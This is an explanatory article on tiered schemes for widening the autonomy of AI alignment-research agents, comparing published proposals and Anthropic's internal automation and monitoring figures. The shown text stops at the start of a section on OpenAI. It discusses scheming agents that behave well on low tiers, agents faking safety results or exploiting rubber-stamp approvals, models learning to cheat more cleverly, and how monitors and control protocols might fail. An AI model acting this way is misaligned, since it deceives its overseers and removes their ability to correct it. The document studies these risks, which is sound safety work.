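# Widening the autonomy of AI alignment researchers in steps tied to evidence

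## What does it mean to widen an AI alignment researcher's autonomy in steps?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and how to tell whether they do. AI agents, programs built on language models that write code, run it and act on the results over many steps, already do part of this research. Humans can give them more of it by degrees. At one end, a human designs an experiment, such as a comparison of two training methods that might stop a model from flattering its users, and an agent writes the code, runs both versions and reports the scores. At the other end, an agent weighs all the evidence about the next model and decides whether it is safe to train. A mistake in the experiment wastes some computing time, but a mistake in the safety decision could put a dangerous system into use while everyone responsible believes it is safe.

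Widening autonomy in steps means giving agents more freedom in stages, from running experiments towards making decisions, and requiring them to earn each stage. An *automated alignment researcher* is an AI agent that does research on making AI systems safe, with some freedom over how it does so. A *tier* is a defined scope of work, access and human review for such an agent. A *ladder* is an ordered set of tiers with a rule for moving up or down, and an *evidence threshold* is the result that somebody must show before the agent moves up a tier.

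Firms already widen their employees' autonomy in steps. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives examples from the company's own staff. A new employee fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows under load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic rates its Claude models as equal to skilled humans, or better, at executing a well-specified experiment, but well behind them at choosing goals. Moving a model up a tier differs from promoting an employee because it widens the autonomy of every copy at once, including copies that share the same flaw.

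### Why laboratories want to automate the work

The plan goes back at least to Jan Leike's *alignment mvp* (2022), written while he was on OpenAI's alignment team. MVP stands for "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike meant a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. His team had more ideas than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation make more alignment progress by buying more computing power. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. Judging an idea is also often easier than coming up with one, so a researcher might sample a million ideas from a model and keep the best.

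One objection is that people may not recognise a good idea when they see it. Leike answered that the same failing would block good ideas from humans too. That seems right but incomplete, because the best-looking of a million machine-made ideas has been selected much more harshly for looking good than a colleague's proposal has. Some of the ideas that survive will have flaws that the judge happens to miss.

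In 2023 OpenAI formed a team to pursue this idea. The Superalignment team (discussed in AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023), led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set out to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years. It planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human level and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's main argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is about speed. He describes one feedback loop in which capable AI helps developers build more capable AI, and another in which safe access to capable AI helps them handle it safely. If the capability loop runs on fast machine labour while the safety loop depends on slow, scarce human labour, the humans will probably run out of time unless developers hold capabilities back or the safety problem turns out to be small.

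Carlsmith adopts the term "alignment MVP" but gives it a stricter meaning: AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues that building this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. The route through an automated researcher is therefore open wherever humans could build an aligned superintelligence alone, and perhaps in some cases where they couldn't, because they might be able to build the MVP but need its help with everything after. This argument is only about what is possible, and a developer in a hurry could still mistake a bad automated researcher for a good one.

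Leike himself saw a drawback. Researchers spend most of their hours in empirical alignment research on the same tasks as in ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that can do alignment research is close to one that speeds up AI in general. He expected that speedup to happen anyway. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's link to the post, *a minimal viable product for alignment*, thought getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly, but still saw "tons of ways" delegating it could fail.

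### What a tier contains

A tier has to settle four things:

- **Questions.** The agent may test only a hypothesis that a human wrote, or choose hypotheses within a topic, or choose the topic.
- **Access.** This covers tools, computing power and data: whether the agent can reach the internet, how many processors it gets, whether it can read the test that will score its work, whether it can change the training code of a model that people use.
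- **Time unchecked.** The limit can be in hours or in number of actions before a person looks.
- **Review.** Somebody may read every line of code, or a final write-up, or only the alarms from a monitoring system. It also matters whether that somebody wants the result to come out well.

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to reduce flattery in a small model. On a low tier, a human gives the agent ten candidate methods, one offline machine and a day to run, and a researcher reads all its code. On a higher tier, the agent devises its own methods, uses a large cluster for two weeks and hands in a report. The laboratory could change each of these four parts separately. For example, it could let the agent pick its own questions but keep it offline, which is probably safer than assigning its questions and giving it internet access. Leike thought that an AI could be very helpful for alignment research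 without access to the open internet.

The kind of research matters as well as the amount of freedom. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it), and direct work (making a particular system more aligned, for instance through its training data). He counts benchmark design as conceptual research, although the same people currently usually design the benchmarks and run the experiments. A tier that permits "empirical research" therefore needs to specify who writes the tests, because an agent that writes the tests and also trains the model being tested has much more freedom than the label implies.

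### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the safety decision

Tasks also differ in how well anyone can check them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, taken from Leike. A *crisp task* has clear success criteria that experts agree on. Examples are writing the code for an experiment and raising a model's score on a fixed honesty test without lowering its score on a fixed capability test. A *fuzzy task* has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Examples in alignment are deciding what a result from a small, deliberately flawed model implies about the next large one, and deciding how strongly ten experiments support a conclusion when all ten rest on the same assumption.

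A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the phrase *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* for cases where human judgement is systematically flawed, and both of the alignment examples above fit that description. A task that looks crisp can also depend on fuzzy judgements. Automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model, looks like a task with a countable result, but what the count means depends on which behaviours the agent looks for, how the test environment is built and how ambiguous transcripts are read.

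Carlsmith divides the spectrum further, into three kinds of work. People can judge "number-go-up" work by whether a metric improved, and "normal science" by whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. "Conceptual research" has neither experiments nor formal methods, so people have to judge it by thinking about it, as they do in philosophy. He counts much alignment research as normal science, which humans have a decent record of judging, and he hopes that automating this part will produce better tools for judging the rest. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried, because decisions about safety depend mainly on the fuzzy judgements.

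They call the product of that decision an *overall safety assessment*. In their model of the process, copies of Agent N work with humans to research the alignment of its successor, and the output is an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

*Scheming* here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent that exploits a badly written test to get a higher score is misbehaving, but it isn't necessarily scheming. An overall safety assessment can take the form of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assessment can also be a risk report, or the judgement of a single person or AI.

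*Deference* means relying on an AI's judgement without being able to check it. Carlsmith's nearest term is "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. He says an alignment MVP does not require hand-off. Automated research could run without waiting for anyone, while people evaluate the work as it comes and step in when they find a problem. So the top tier of a ladder can stop short of deference, and the ladder's designer has to decide whether it does.

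### Three kinds of evidence

A *testbed* is a research environment that scores an agent's result against a known answer or a fixed measure. In one study on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic had AI agents devise training methods against alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method's score was the share of "safety headroom" it closed, where headroom is the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one. A method that lifts a model from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes three quarters of the headroom.

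An *audit* is a search for problems in an agent or its work that the scores do not measure. In the same Anthropic study, after the benchmarks, the researchers tested the model produced by the best method with Petri, a behavioural audit that runs over many turns of conversation, and the model remained safer there too. This audit examined what the agents had produced, whereas an audit of the agents themselves would have to examine their logs to find out how they reached the result.

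A *track record* is the logged history of an agent's real work, including its errors and violations. There are few public examples. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes what is probably the closest. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the human had chosen a poor next step, and checked whether a model would have suggested a better one. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 six months earlier.

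Those numbers give some evidence about judgement on real work, which a testbed may not. But the sample contains only moments when the human went wrong, so it cannot show how often the model would have talked a researcher out of a good idea. The model also only made suggestions and was not free to act on them. A usable track record would need to include cases where the researcher was right and cases where the model could act on its suggestions, plus a count of violations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes tracking "AI subversion incidents" among other metrics, which would supply part of that count.

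### Steps against a single handover

The main argument for widening autonomy in steps is that errors surface while they do little harm. Suppose an agent habitually drops the runs that spoil its result. On a low tier, where a person reads the code, the laboratory loses a week and learns something about the agent. If the laboratory granted full autonomy all at once, it might first encounter the same habit in an assessment of whether a new model is scheming.

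Steps matter all the more because each assessment relies on the one before it, so a mistake in one undermines those that follow. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Agent 0 helps to establish that Agent 1 can be trusted, and Agent 1 helps to do the same for Agent 2. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the current agent will be able to align its successor.

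Steps also set the stopping points in advance, which helps a developer that may not notice how fast it is moving. According to the Romanian report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, Anthropic admitted to investors in a filing of 2 November 2026 that it had failed in the past to identify significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, and might fail again. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but adds that "we may not be able to trust the work of the AI system".

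Widening autonomy in steps slows research, and Carlsmith's argument from speed shows why that delay can harm safety. While an able agent stays on a low tier, safety research proceeds at closer to human pace. If the tiers slow alignment work and nothing comparable slows capability work, they widen the gap between the two that automation was meant to close.

Reviewing agents' work also takes people's time, which already slows laboratories down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process nobody speeds up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and agents make everything else instantaneous, the project finishes at most five times faster. Agents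 at low tiers get the most review, so a laboratory under pressure always has a reason to promote them early.

The risk of false reassurance is harder to estimate. A passed threshold looks like proof of safety even when the test was weak. Repeated attempts at a threshold can also teach the wrong lesson, since models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, as Christiano and Wiblin (2026) warn in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. A scheming agent would have every reason to behave well on the low tiers. The argument that errors do little harm weakens towards the top tiers, where, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, an overconfident assessment may lead to the release of a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake. All this favours steps over a single handover for the lower and middle tiers, where people can still check the work, but it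 gives much less reason to think that the last step is ever safe to take.

### Whether any developer has published a ladder

As of December 2026, no developer is known to have published a full set of defined autonomy tiers for automated alignment researchers, with an evidence threshold for each tier and a rule for moving a system to a lower one. Developers' internal rules may cover more than their public documents.

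*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a related set of voluntary measures that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". One of them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), is that Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that goes beyond the current frontier before using it to work on later models. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The wait gives people time to study the model, but it ends after a fixed number of days rather than when the model has shown a stated result. It also exempts safety work, so a new model can start on alignment research on its first day.

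## What tiered schemes have been proposed, and what separates one tier from the next?

Researchers have published six proposals for tiered autonomy, but each covers only part of a full scheme. Four concern alignment research and two concern AI agents in general. The general proposals give the most detail on how an agent would formally move between tiers, while the alignment proposals give more detail on what reaching the top tier would mean.

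### What people still check

One way to separate tiers is by what humans still examine. In *Automation collapse*, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute treat automated safety work as the development of an algorithm that takes in data and puts out safe, highly capable AI systems. They distinguish four levels:

1. Humans write the algorithm.
2. AI writes it, and humans check it by experiment.
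3. AI writes it, and humans check the AI's reasoning and experimental designs as well as the results.
4. Humans trust the AI to know when it is right, and stop checking.

Irving and colleagues set aside the fourth level, deference, because it needs more capable AI than most plans for automated alignment would start with.

Suppose the aim is a training method that stops a model from flattering people. At level 2, an agent tries a hundred methods inside a research environment, and a test that humans designed scores each one. At level 3, the agent also invents a new kind of experiment and uses the results to argue that the best method will still work on a much larger model. A person then has to decide whether the argument is sound.

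The agent's work can still count as level 2 even if it needs a long series of steps, such as those it might take to build a honeypot, a situation that tempts a model into misbehaving. The work stays at level 2 if people can check the honeypot in a standard way, by showing it to the model and seeing whether the model misbehaves. So these levels specify only how the work in a tier is reviewed, and a laboratory would have to decide separately what the agent can access and how long it can work unchecked.

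Level 3 can go wrong in both directions. An agent might search through paraphrases of a harmless prompt until one jailbreaks the model, or gets past its safety training. The jailbreak is real, but it is weak evidence that the model misbehaves intentionally, and a reviewer would need to know how the agent found it to see why. A laboratory could therefore reject a reasonably aligned model. Irving and colleagues advise laboratories to decide in advance what standard of evidence such work must meet and who will review it, but they don't propose a standard. Their main argument is that a level-2 method deserves the same scrutiny as one written by humans.

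If a laboratory has a good argument that an automated scheme is safe, they also recommend checking whether nearly the same argument supports a more constrained one. For example, the laboratory might replace an agent that designs its own honeypots with an attacker model that only rewrites transcripts until a second model misbehaves. They don't claim that this always works, but it gives a laboratory a reason to stay on a low tier even when it has the evidence for a higher one. The other proposals mostly lack such a reason.

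Bowkis, Irving and colleagues sketch two stages, divided by who makes the difficult judgements. In the early stage, agents optimise a model against alignment metrics, generate test environments and monitor other models' outputs. Humans set the targets and put together the overall safety assessment, sometimes quite informally. For example, Anthropic included a survey of research staff in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. In the later stage, agents invent the metrics and research programmes, and increasingly write the safety assessments too. Humans evaluate the results, set the broad direction and allocate resources, much as a funding body does.

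The most important change is in who writes the metrics. Agents may exploit a flawed metric written by a human, but other humans have some practice in spotting that kind of flaw. A flaw in a metric written by an agent is likely to be harder to see, and it spreads to every later study that optimises against the same metric. A laboratory could enter the later stage without deciding to, because an agent suggested a metric that worked well and people kept using it.

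Bowkis and colleagues give no rule for moving from the early stage to the later one. The general plan they criticise does end with a condition, which is that humans hand over the main responsibility for research once agents outperform them at all relevant alignment tasks. This condition is barely usable as an evidence threshold for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because people cannot reliably tell whether humans or agents did better.

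### What role the person keeps

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide autonomy by the role of the user. Their five levels apply to any agent, but they transfer easily to a research agent:

- **Operator.** The person plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator.** Both plan and both work, and the person can edit the agent's output or take over a task at any time.
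- **Consultant.** The agent plans and works for long stretches and asks for advice. The person can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- **Approver.** The agent comes to the person only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or wants to do something consequential.
- **Observer.** The person can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can run the same model at any of the five levels. They distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that stops to ask before each step has low autonomy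 and high agency.

The approver level restricts an agent less than its name suggests. A safety test might find that one agent can earn money unaided and that a second cannot because it needs a person's approval. Feng and colleagues point out that if the approval takes only a single click, the two agents carry similar risks. They also worry that people will approve requests without reading them, and that misaligned agents might exploit this to gain more freedom.

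The scheme that defines its tiers by the user's role counts other AI agents as users. This is sensible for software in general, but when the agent is an alignment researcher, a laboratory could truthfully report that every consequential action had an approver even if the approver was another copy of the same model. A scheme based on user roles would therefore have to specify which roles a human must fill.

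To make the levels enforceable, Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would also run its own private tests. Each certificate would cover one agent in one environment. The developer would have to renew it after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, although a small change might get a quicker review.

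This procedure is clear, but the autonomy case shows only that an agent stays within its level. A tiered scheme also has to establish whether the agent deserves that level and what it would have to do to deserve the next one.

Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy has a related problem. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen pass mark, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more help until it reaches the mark. The amount of help it needed determines its level. With a pass mark of 80 percent, an agent that completes 60 percent of the tasks alone and 85 percent with approvals would be rated at the approver level. That level mostly reflects the agent's ability, which Feng and colleagues had set out to separate from autonomy. The evaluation also doesn't measure safety, so an agent that reached the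 pass mark alone by cheating undetected would be rated fully autonomous.

### When a handover would be justified

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher whose 2025 plan was among those Bowkis and colleagues drew on, starts from the highest tier and asks when a developer can safely "pass the buck" to AI. He defines a developer as having passed the buck once AI agents do most of its internal software research on AI and human oversight of those agents has little effect on safety.

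Clymer thinks human influence declines continuously, with no discrete moment at which humans leave the loop, so a handover of this kind can happen without being announced. He imagines a researcher whose agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day while she still presses the approve button. Even if she needed only ten minutes to review each task, one day's output would occupy more than 200 people for eight hours. The laboratory would formally still be on the tier where a human approves everything, but she would be approving work without properly reviewing it and would not know if the agents faked a safety result.

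Clymer describes three strategies for the handover, which differ in the task that the AI takes on:

- **One-time handover.** The AI does all the remaining work of creating a safe superintelligence.
- **Iterated handover.** The AI only has to build a more capable successor that the developer can trust, and the successor carries on from there.
- **Deference to an adviser.** The AI judges whether the developer should trust that same AI with one of the other two tasks.

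These strategies are alternatives rather than successive tiers, since any one of them would be enough to entrust the rest of development to AI. The adviser has the smallest job, but relying on it is also the most circular. Clymer recommends combining the strategies, partly because a developer that only asks for advice may not know what the adviser should have considered.

Clymer argues that a handover improves safety if two conditions hold. The first is that the agents are more capable than the humans they replace on every dimension that matters for the task, including conceptual ability, anticipating the effects of their own actions and looking for places where they might be wrong. He expects this to be fairly easy to establish, and suggests that developers assess agents much as employers assess job candidates.

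The second condition is that the agents are more trustworthy than the humans they replace. Clymer calls an agent trustworthy if its behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in use, in every respect that matters for safety. This condition is harder to establish, because an agent that behaves well only when it expects a test would look just as good in tests. He gives four arguments that a developer could combine.

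The first argument is that the agents are roughly aligned and will stay that way until they finish. The second relies on control, meaning measures that stop an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. Clymer sketches a system of four models that test one another, so an attack would go unnoticed only if all four misbehaved within a short time. The third is that if agents have already done years' worth of supervised research on whether to hand over, and more would hardly change the answer, the developer loses little by accepting it. The last relies on incentives, such as paying agents for catching each other's misconduct.

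Clymer would much rather rely on alignment than on automated control, which he thinks is brittle and wants only as a second layer. He says incentives give less assurance than either. The argument from supervised work is the most interesting for a tiered scheme, because its evidence comes from a lower tier. People would read samples of the logs, ask whether the agents had considered some objection, and follow a pointer to the place where they had. Before that, a red team, a group that plays the attacker, would plant errors and sabotage in such work to see whether the checks find them. This is the closest Clymer comes to granting agents more autonomy based on their record.

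Both of his conditions compare agents with humans. He deliberately leaves out the absolute level of risk, which he considers too difficult to assess, and considers only whether a handover is safer than continued human oversight. He is right that human oversight is not automatically safe, since overseers can leak secrets, tamper with training data or make mistakes. But a laboratory with poor human oversight would meet the conditions sooner than a careful one, because its agents would have a lower standard to beat, and the conditions would not require it to fix its oversight first.

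### Deferring on some tasks before others

Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes more of the intermediate tiers. At one end of its spectrum, developers treat an AI as a worst-case schemer and rely on control. At the other, they defer to it fully, trusting it with everything and unable to contain it if it turned out to be badly misaligned. Between these ends, both the trust and the loss of control can vary by degrees.

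In *partial deference*, a laboratory might keep weak control that can catch some kinds of misalignment. It would defer to the AI in certain hard-to-check fields, while humans do the work in others. For instance, if the AI is good enough at alignment research but poor at strategy, humans could keep making the strategic decisions until a later model can take over. A laboratory can also defer *task by task*, trusting the AI fully on some tasks and keeping the others under control. Greenblatt expects this to matter well before full deference.

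A laboratory can defer to an agent on a task, accepting its final answer without being able to check it, and still enforce security limits on the agent's actions while it works. For instance, the laboratory could accept the agent's judgment of which of two explanations better fits an experiment but keep it off the internet the whole time. Few of the other schemes separate trust in an answer from freedom of action so clearly.

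Greenblatt sets targets for both ability and alignment, though he cautions that nobody really knows what level is sufficient. The AI should be able to compete with top human experts in safety research, including at messy conceptual work and at strategic decisions where feedback is poor. For alignment, he suggests a reasonable baseline is an outcome as acceptable as if a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers had done the work. The AI should accept shutdown and modification through official channels and should not seek power for itself. It must remain aligned throughout a project in which perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies work for months at 50 times human speed.

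He would also hand over only to AI that is slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable AI is more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. This differs in emphasis from Clymer, who asks for agents that exceed humans on every relevant dimension. His reasoning also implies that a laboratory should not give each new model the top tier its predecessor held just because the new model is more capable.

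To find out whether an AI meets the targets, Redwood Research's proposal relies mainly on behavioural tests, which look at what an AI does and not at its internal workings. Greenblatt assumes that separate work has already dealt with scheming and with other things that would make such tests misleading, such as tampered training data. That is a large assumption, as he acknowledges. Within it, he describes several kinds of test:

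- **Analogies.** The AI does research in a field that humans can judge better, such as string theory, after the developer has removed known results from its training data.
- **Work tests.** The AI does real work of the kind the laboratory wants to automate, starting with projects that are not immediately dangerous.
- **Interviews and exams.** Narrow questions probe one ability or one kind of decision.
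- **Honeypots.** These can reveal some kinds of misalignment quickly and cheaply.

He also suggests using unpublished conceptual research from safety organisations, since an AI cannot have seen the answers in training.

A work test could be very large. If a laboratory expected the AI to work on its own for five months, it could first run a one-month trial. At 50 times human speed, the trial would cover roughly four years of human work, and good behaviour would have to last only five times as long as in the trial. Marking the test would be harder, because checking a project in messy conceptual fields can take about as long as doing it, and the reviewers might need years.

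Laboratories will also be tempted to keep adjusting a model until it passes. Greenblatt recommends selecting methods with one set of tests and checking them against a sufficiently different set. He would also like developers to vary the quality of oversight during training and measure how alignment on hard-to-check tasks changes. If performance drops sharply under slightly worse oversight, it will probably also drop on work that nobody can oversee. He doubts that these relationships can be measured cleanly in practice.

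None of these tests has a pass mark. The decision to defer depends on an *indifference point*, where the laboratory's best guess is that deferring beats the alternatives, which changes with circumstances. Greenblatt thinks it could make sense for a laboratory with very little time left to defer, as a last resort, even to AI that was probably scheming. He says he is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that deference would go well.

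A moving threshold may be the right way to choose between bad options, but it loses much of the usefulness of a fixed one. A laboratory will lower its threshold if it believes a rival is close behind, and laboratories in a race tend to believe that. Public scrutiny may not help much either. Greenblatt notes that deferring to AI sounds scarier than training a more powerful one, so companies might deny that they are deferring. Together with Clymer's rubber-stamping researcher, this suggests that a laboratory could reach the top tier without a formal decision or public statement.

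### A rule for promotion and demotion

The most explicit rule for moving an agent between tiers comes from outside alignment research. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns a professional's way of working, with a separate tier for each of its skills. Weber and Taneja work at the company Pheo, and their examples of professional work include coaching.

A new skill starts at Pre-L0, where the agent only watches. At L0 the agent writes drafts, and a person reviews each one before it takes effect. At L1 its outputs are candidates for real use, but a person must approve them before they have any external effect. At L2 the agent acts on its own under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

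The move from Pre-L0 to L0 requires only a person's permission after a period of observation. For each later promotion, Weber and Taneja divide the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculate a correction rate for each window:

correction rate = outputs that needed a human correction / all outputs in the window

The agent moves up only if

- the current rate is lower than the rate three windows earlier,
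- the current rate is at or below a fixed ceiling,
- enough of the outputs reach a minimum quality score, where a validated way of scoring exists, and
- a person authorises the promotion and the system records it.

Suppose each window contains 50 outputs and the ceiling is 10 percent. An agent that needs 15, 11, 8 and 4 corrections in successive windows has correction rates of 30, 22, 16 and 8 percent. It passes the first two conditions because its final rate is below both its initial rate and the ceiling. If its quality scores are good enough, a person can then decide whether to promote it.

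If the correction rate rises above a second limit, or the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar work gets too high, the system demotes the skill immediately, without waiting for a person. To regain the higher tier, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. Making demotion easier than promotion seems right for safety research, because wrongly promoting an agent may do much more harm than the time lost by wrongly demoting one.

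The formula's first condition requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent that never needs correcting can never meet it. A more serious flaw is that an agent also appears to improve when its reviewer stops paying attention and so makes fewer corrections. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend monitoring how engaged reviewers are, with occasional planted errors as a check. The correction rate is even less informative at L2, where people look only at exceptions. A low rate there may mean only that nobody read the outputs, so the system has to rely on its automatic quality and drift checks.

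Weber and Taneja leave the most important numbers open, including the ceiling, the demotion limit and the size of a window. Their pilot reports no promotions or demotions, so it gives no evidence about the ladder. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one AI model generating answers and another scoring them from 0 to 1. Turning the professional's material into structured guidance raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the requests moved to a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and a change of method restored it. They report no confidence intervals, and the second model scored the answers before any human had validated them.

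Their idea of one tier per skill would still suit an automated alignment researcher, whose skills are very uneven. A laboratory could let an agent write experimental code at L2 while keeping its interpretations of results at L0. The correction rate would be much more informative about the code, which is a crisp task, than about the interpretations, where an uncorrected error may look like a correct answer.

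### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What defines a tier | What evidence moves it | Who decides | Whether it can go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation collapse* | Who writes the alignment method and what humans check | None for moving between levels; level 2 needs its own safety case | Left open | Left open |
| Clymer | Which remaining safety task the AI takes over | Agents more capable and more trustworthy than the humans they replace | The developer, possibly on an AI's advice | Under automated control, an alarm pauses the work |
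| Redwood Research | Which tasks the AI does on trust, and how much control remains | Behavioural tests without a pass mark, once scheming is ruled out | The developer, by comparing the alternatives | The AI itself can halt deference and bring humans back |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Whether humans or agents make the difficult judgements | None between the two stages | Left open | Left open |
| Feng and colleagues | The role that the user keeps | An autonomy case and outside tests, which show that the agent stays within its level | The developer chooses the level and an outside body certifies it | A change of agent or environment requires renewal |
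| Weber and Taneja | How far a skill can act without review | Correction rate and, where available, quality score | A person authorises each promotion | Yes, automatically |

*Automation collapse* and Bowkis and colleagues mainly name levels. Clymer and Greenblatt specify kinds of evidence but not how much would be enough. Feng and colleagues specify a procedure for a different question, and Weber and Taneja give a rule but leave out most of its numbers. The schemes that come closest to a usable threshold are the least related to alignment research, and they rely on reviewers who can recognise a mistake.

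Handovers also become harder to reverse at higher tiers. At Weber and Taneja's lower tiers, people are still reading the work and can take it back the same day. Under full deference in Redwood Research's proposal, the AI itself is responsible for reassessing the arrangement and calling humans in if that would be better. Greenblatt adds that if the AI clearly outperformed humans and there was no way to slow down, letting it repair the problem would be better than halting. That may well be true, but by then reversing the handover depends on the judgement of the AI that would lose its autonomy, and the humans who would take over may no longer know enough about the work to do it.

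## How much autonomy do AI researchers have inside laboratories now?

At the leading laboratories, AI agents now do large parts of most research work, while people still choose nearly all the goals. Most of this autonomy seems to have grown through use, as researchers saw that agents could handle bigger jobs, assigned them those jobs and gradually stopped reading everything they did. The rest was granted by somebody who decided in advance what an agent may do, for example that it may run experiments on one offline machine for a day. A plan to widen autonomy in steps controls only the autonomy that somebody grants, so its designer needs to know how much the agents already have.

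Public benchmarks reveal little about how much autonomy AI researchers have inside laboratories. CORE-Bench, for instance, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from about 20 percent success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. But a laboratory could give a model with a perfect score a great deal of freedom or none. Evidence of autonomy has to come from inside the companies, and they have supplied most of it.

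### Anthropic's automation index

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. They cover the share of the company's AI research and development (R&D) that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

For the first of these, Anthropic built a prototype R&D Automation Index on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, split the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks. The tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Its authors then rated how far AI automates each task:

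| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing how the work gets done or who does it |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a human does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
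| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of two training methods makes a model flatter its users less. At level 3, a researcher specifies the runs, an agent writes the code, and the researcher decides what to try after each result. At level 4, the researcher asks the agent to find out which method works better, steps in if it goes wrong, and accepts or rejects its write-up. At level 5 of Anthropic's version of the scale, as described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the agent would notice the flattery itself, decide what to do about it, develop and test a fix, and deploy it.

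Anthropic found that Claude led 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but had not reached level 5 in any area the company measured.

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic's have a further weakness because Anthropic used its own models to make them, and a model may overrate the work of similar models. The models worked from internal records such as Slack messages, which may omit the thinking a researcher did before typing a request and so make the agent's part look bigger. A constant bias would distort the 26 percent more than the rise, but the bias would be constant only if the same rater applied the same standard in both months.

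The results also depend heavily on the boundary between levels 3 and 4, because roughly two thirds of the work is at level 3 and a slightly more generous reading of "most of the task" could move much of it to level 4. Still, if the true trend were flat, only a very large change in standard could make it look like a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent, so the direction is probably right.

"Leads" describes how much of the work the AI does, but not how carefully anyone supervises it. Clymer's imaginary researcher, who approves thousands of tasks a day without reading them properly, and a colleague who checks every line would both have agents at level 4. If the researcher stopped approving tasks, her agents would move to level 5, although her oversight had hardly changed.

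### How many actions a person sees

According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent executes it. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made that month, or at least 21,000.

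A second system examines the activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people review about 50 of the highest-priority cases. Researchers also supervise the agents they work with, but automated systems do nearly all the checking across the platform.

The monitor is closer to granted autonomy than anything in the index, since it applies the same check to every action regardless of what an individual researcher prefers. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses most of the harmful actions they try. To tell these apart, somebody would have to plant actions that the monitor should block and count how many it caught.

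### OpenAI's research intern

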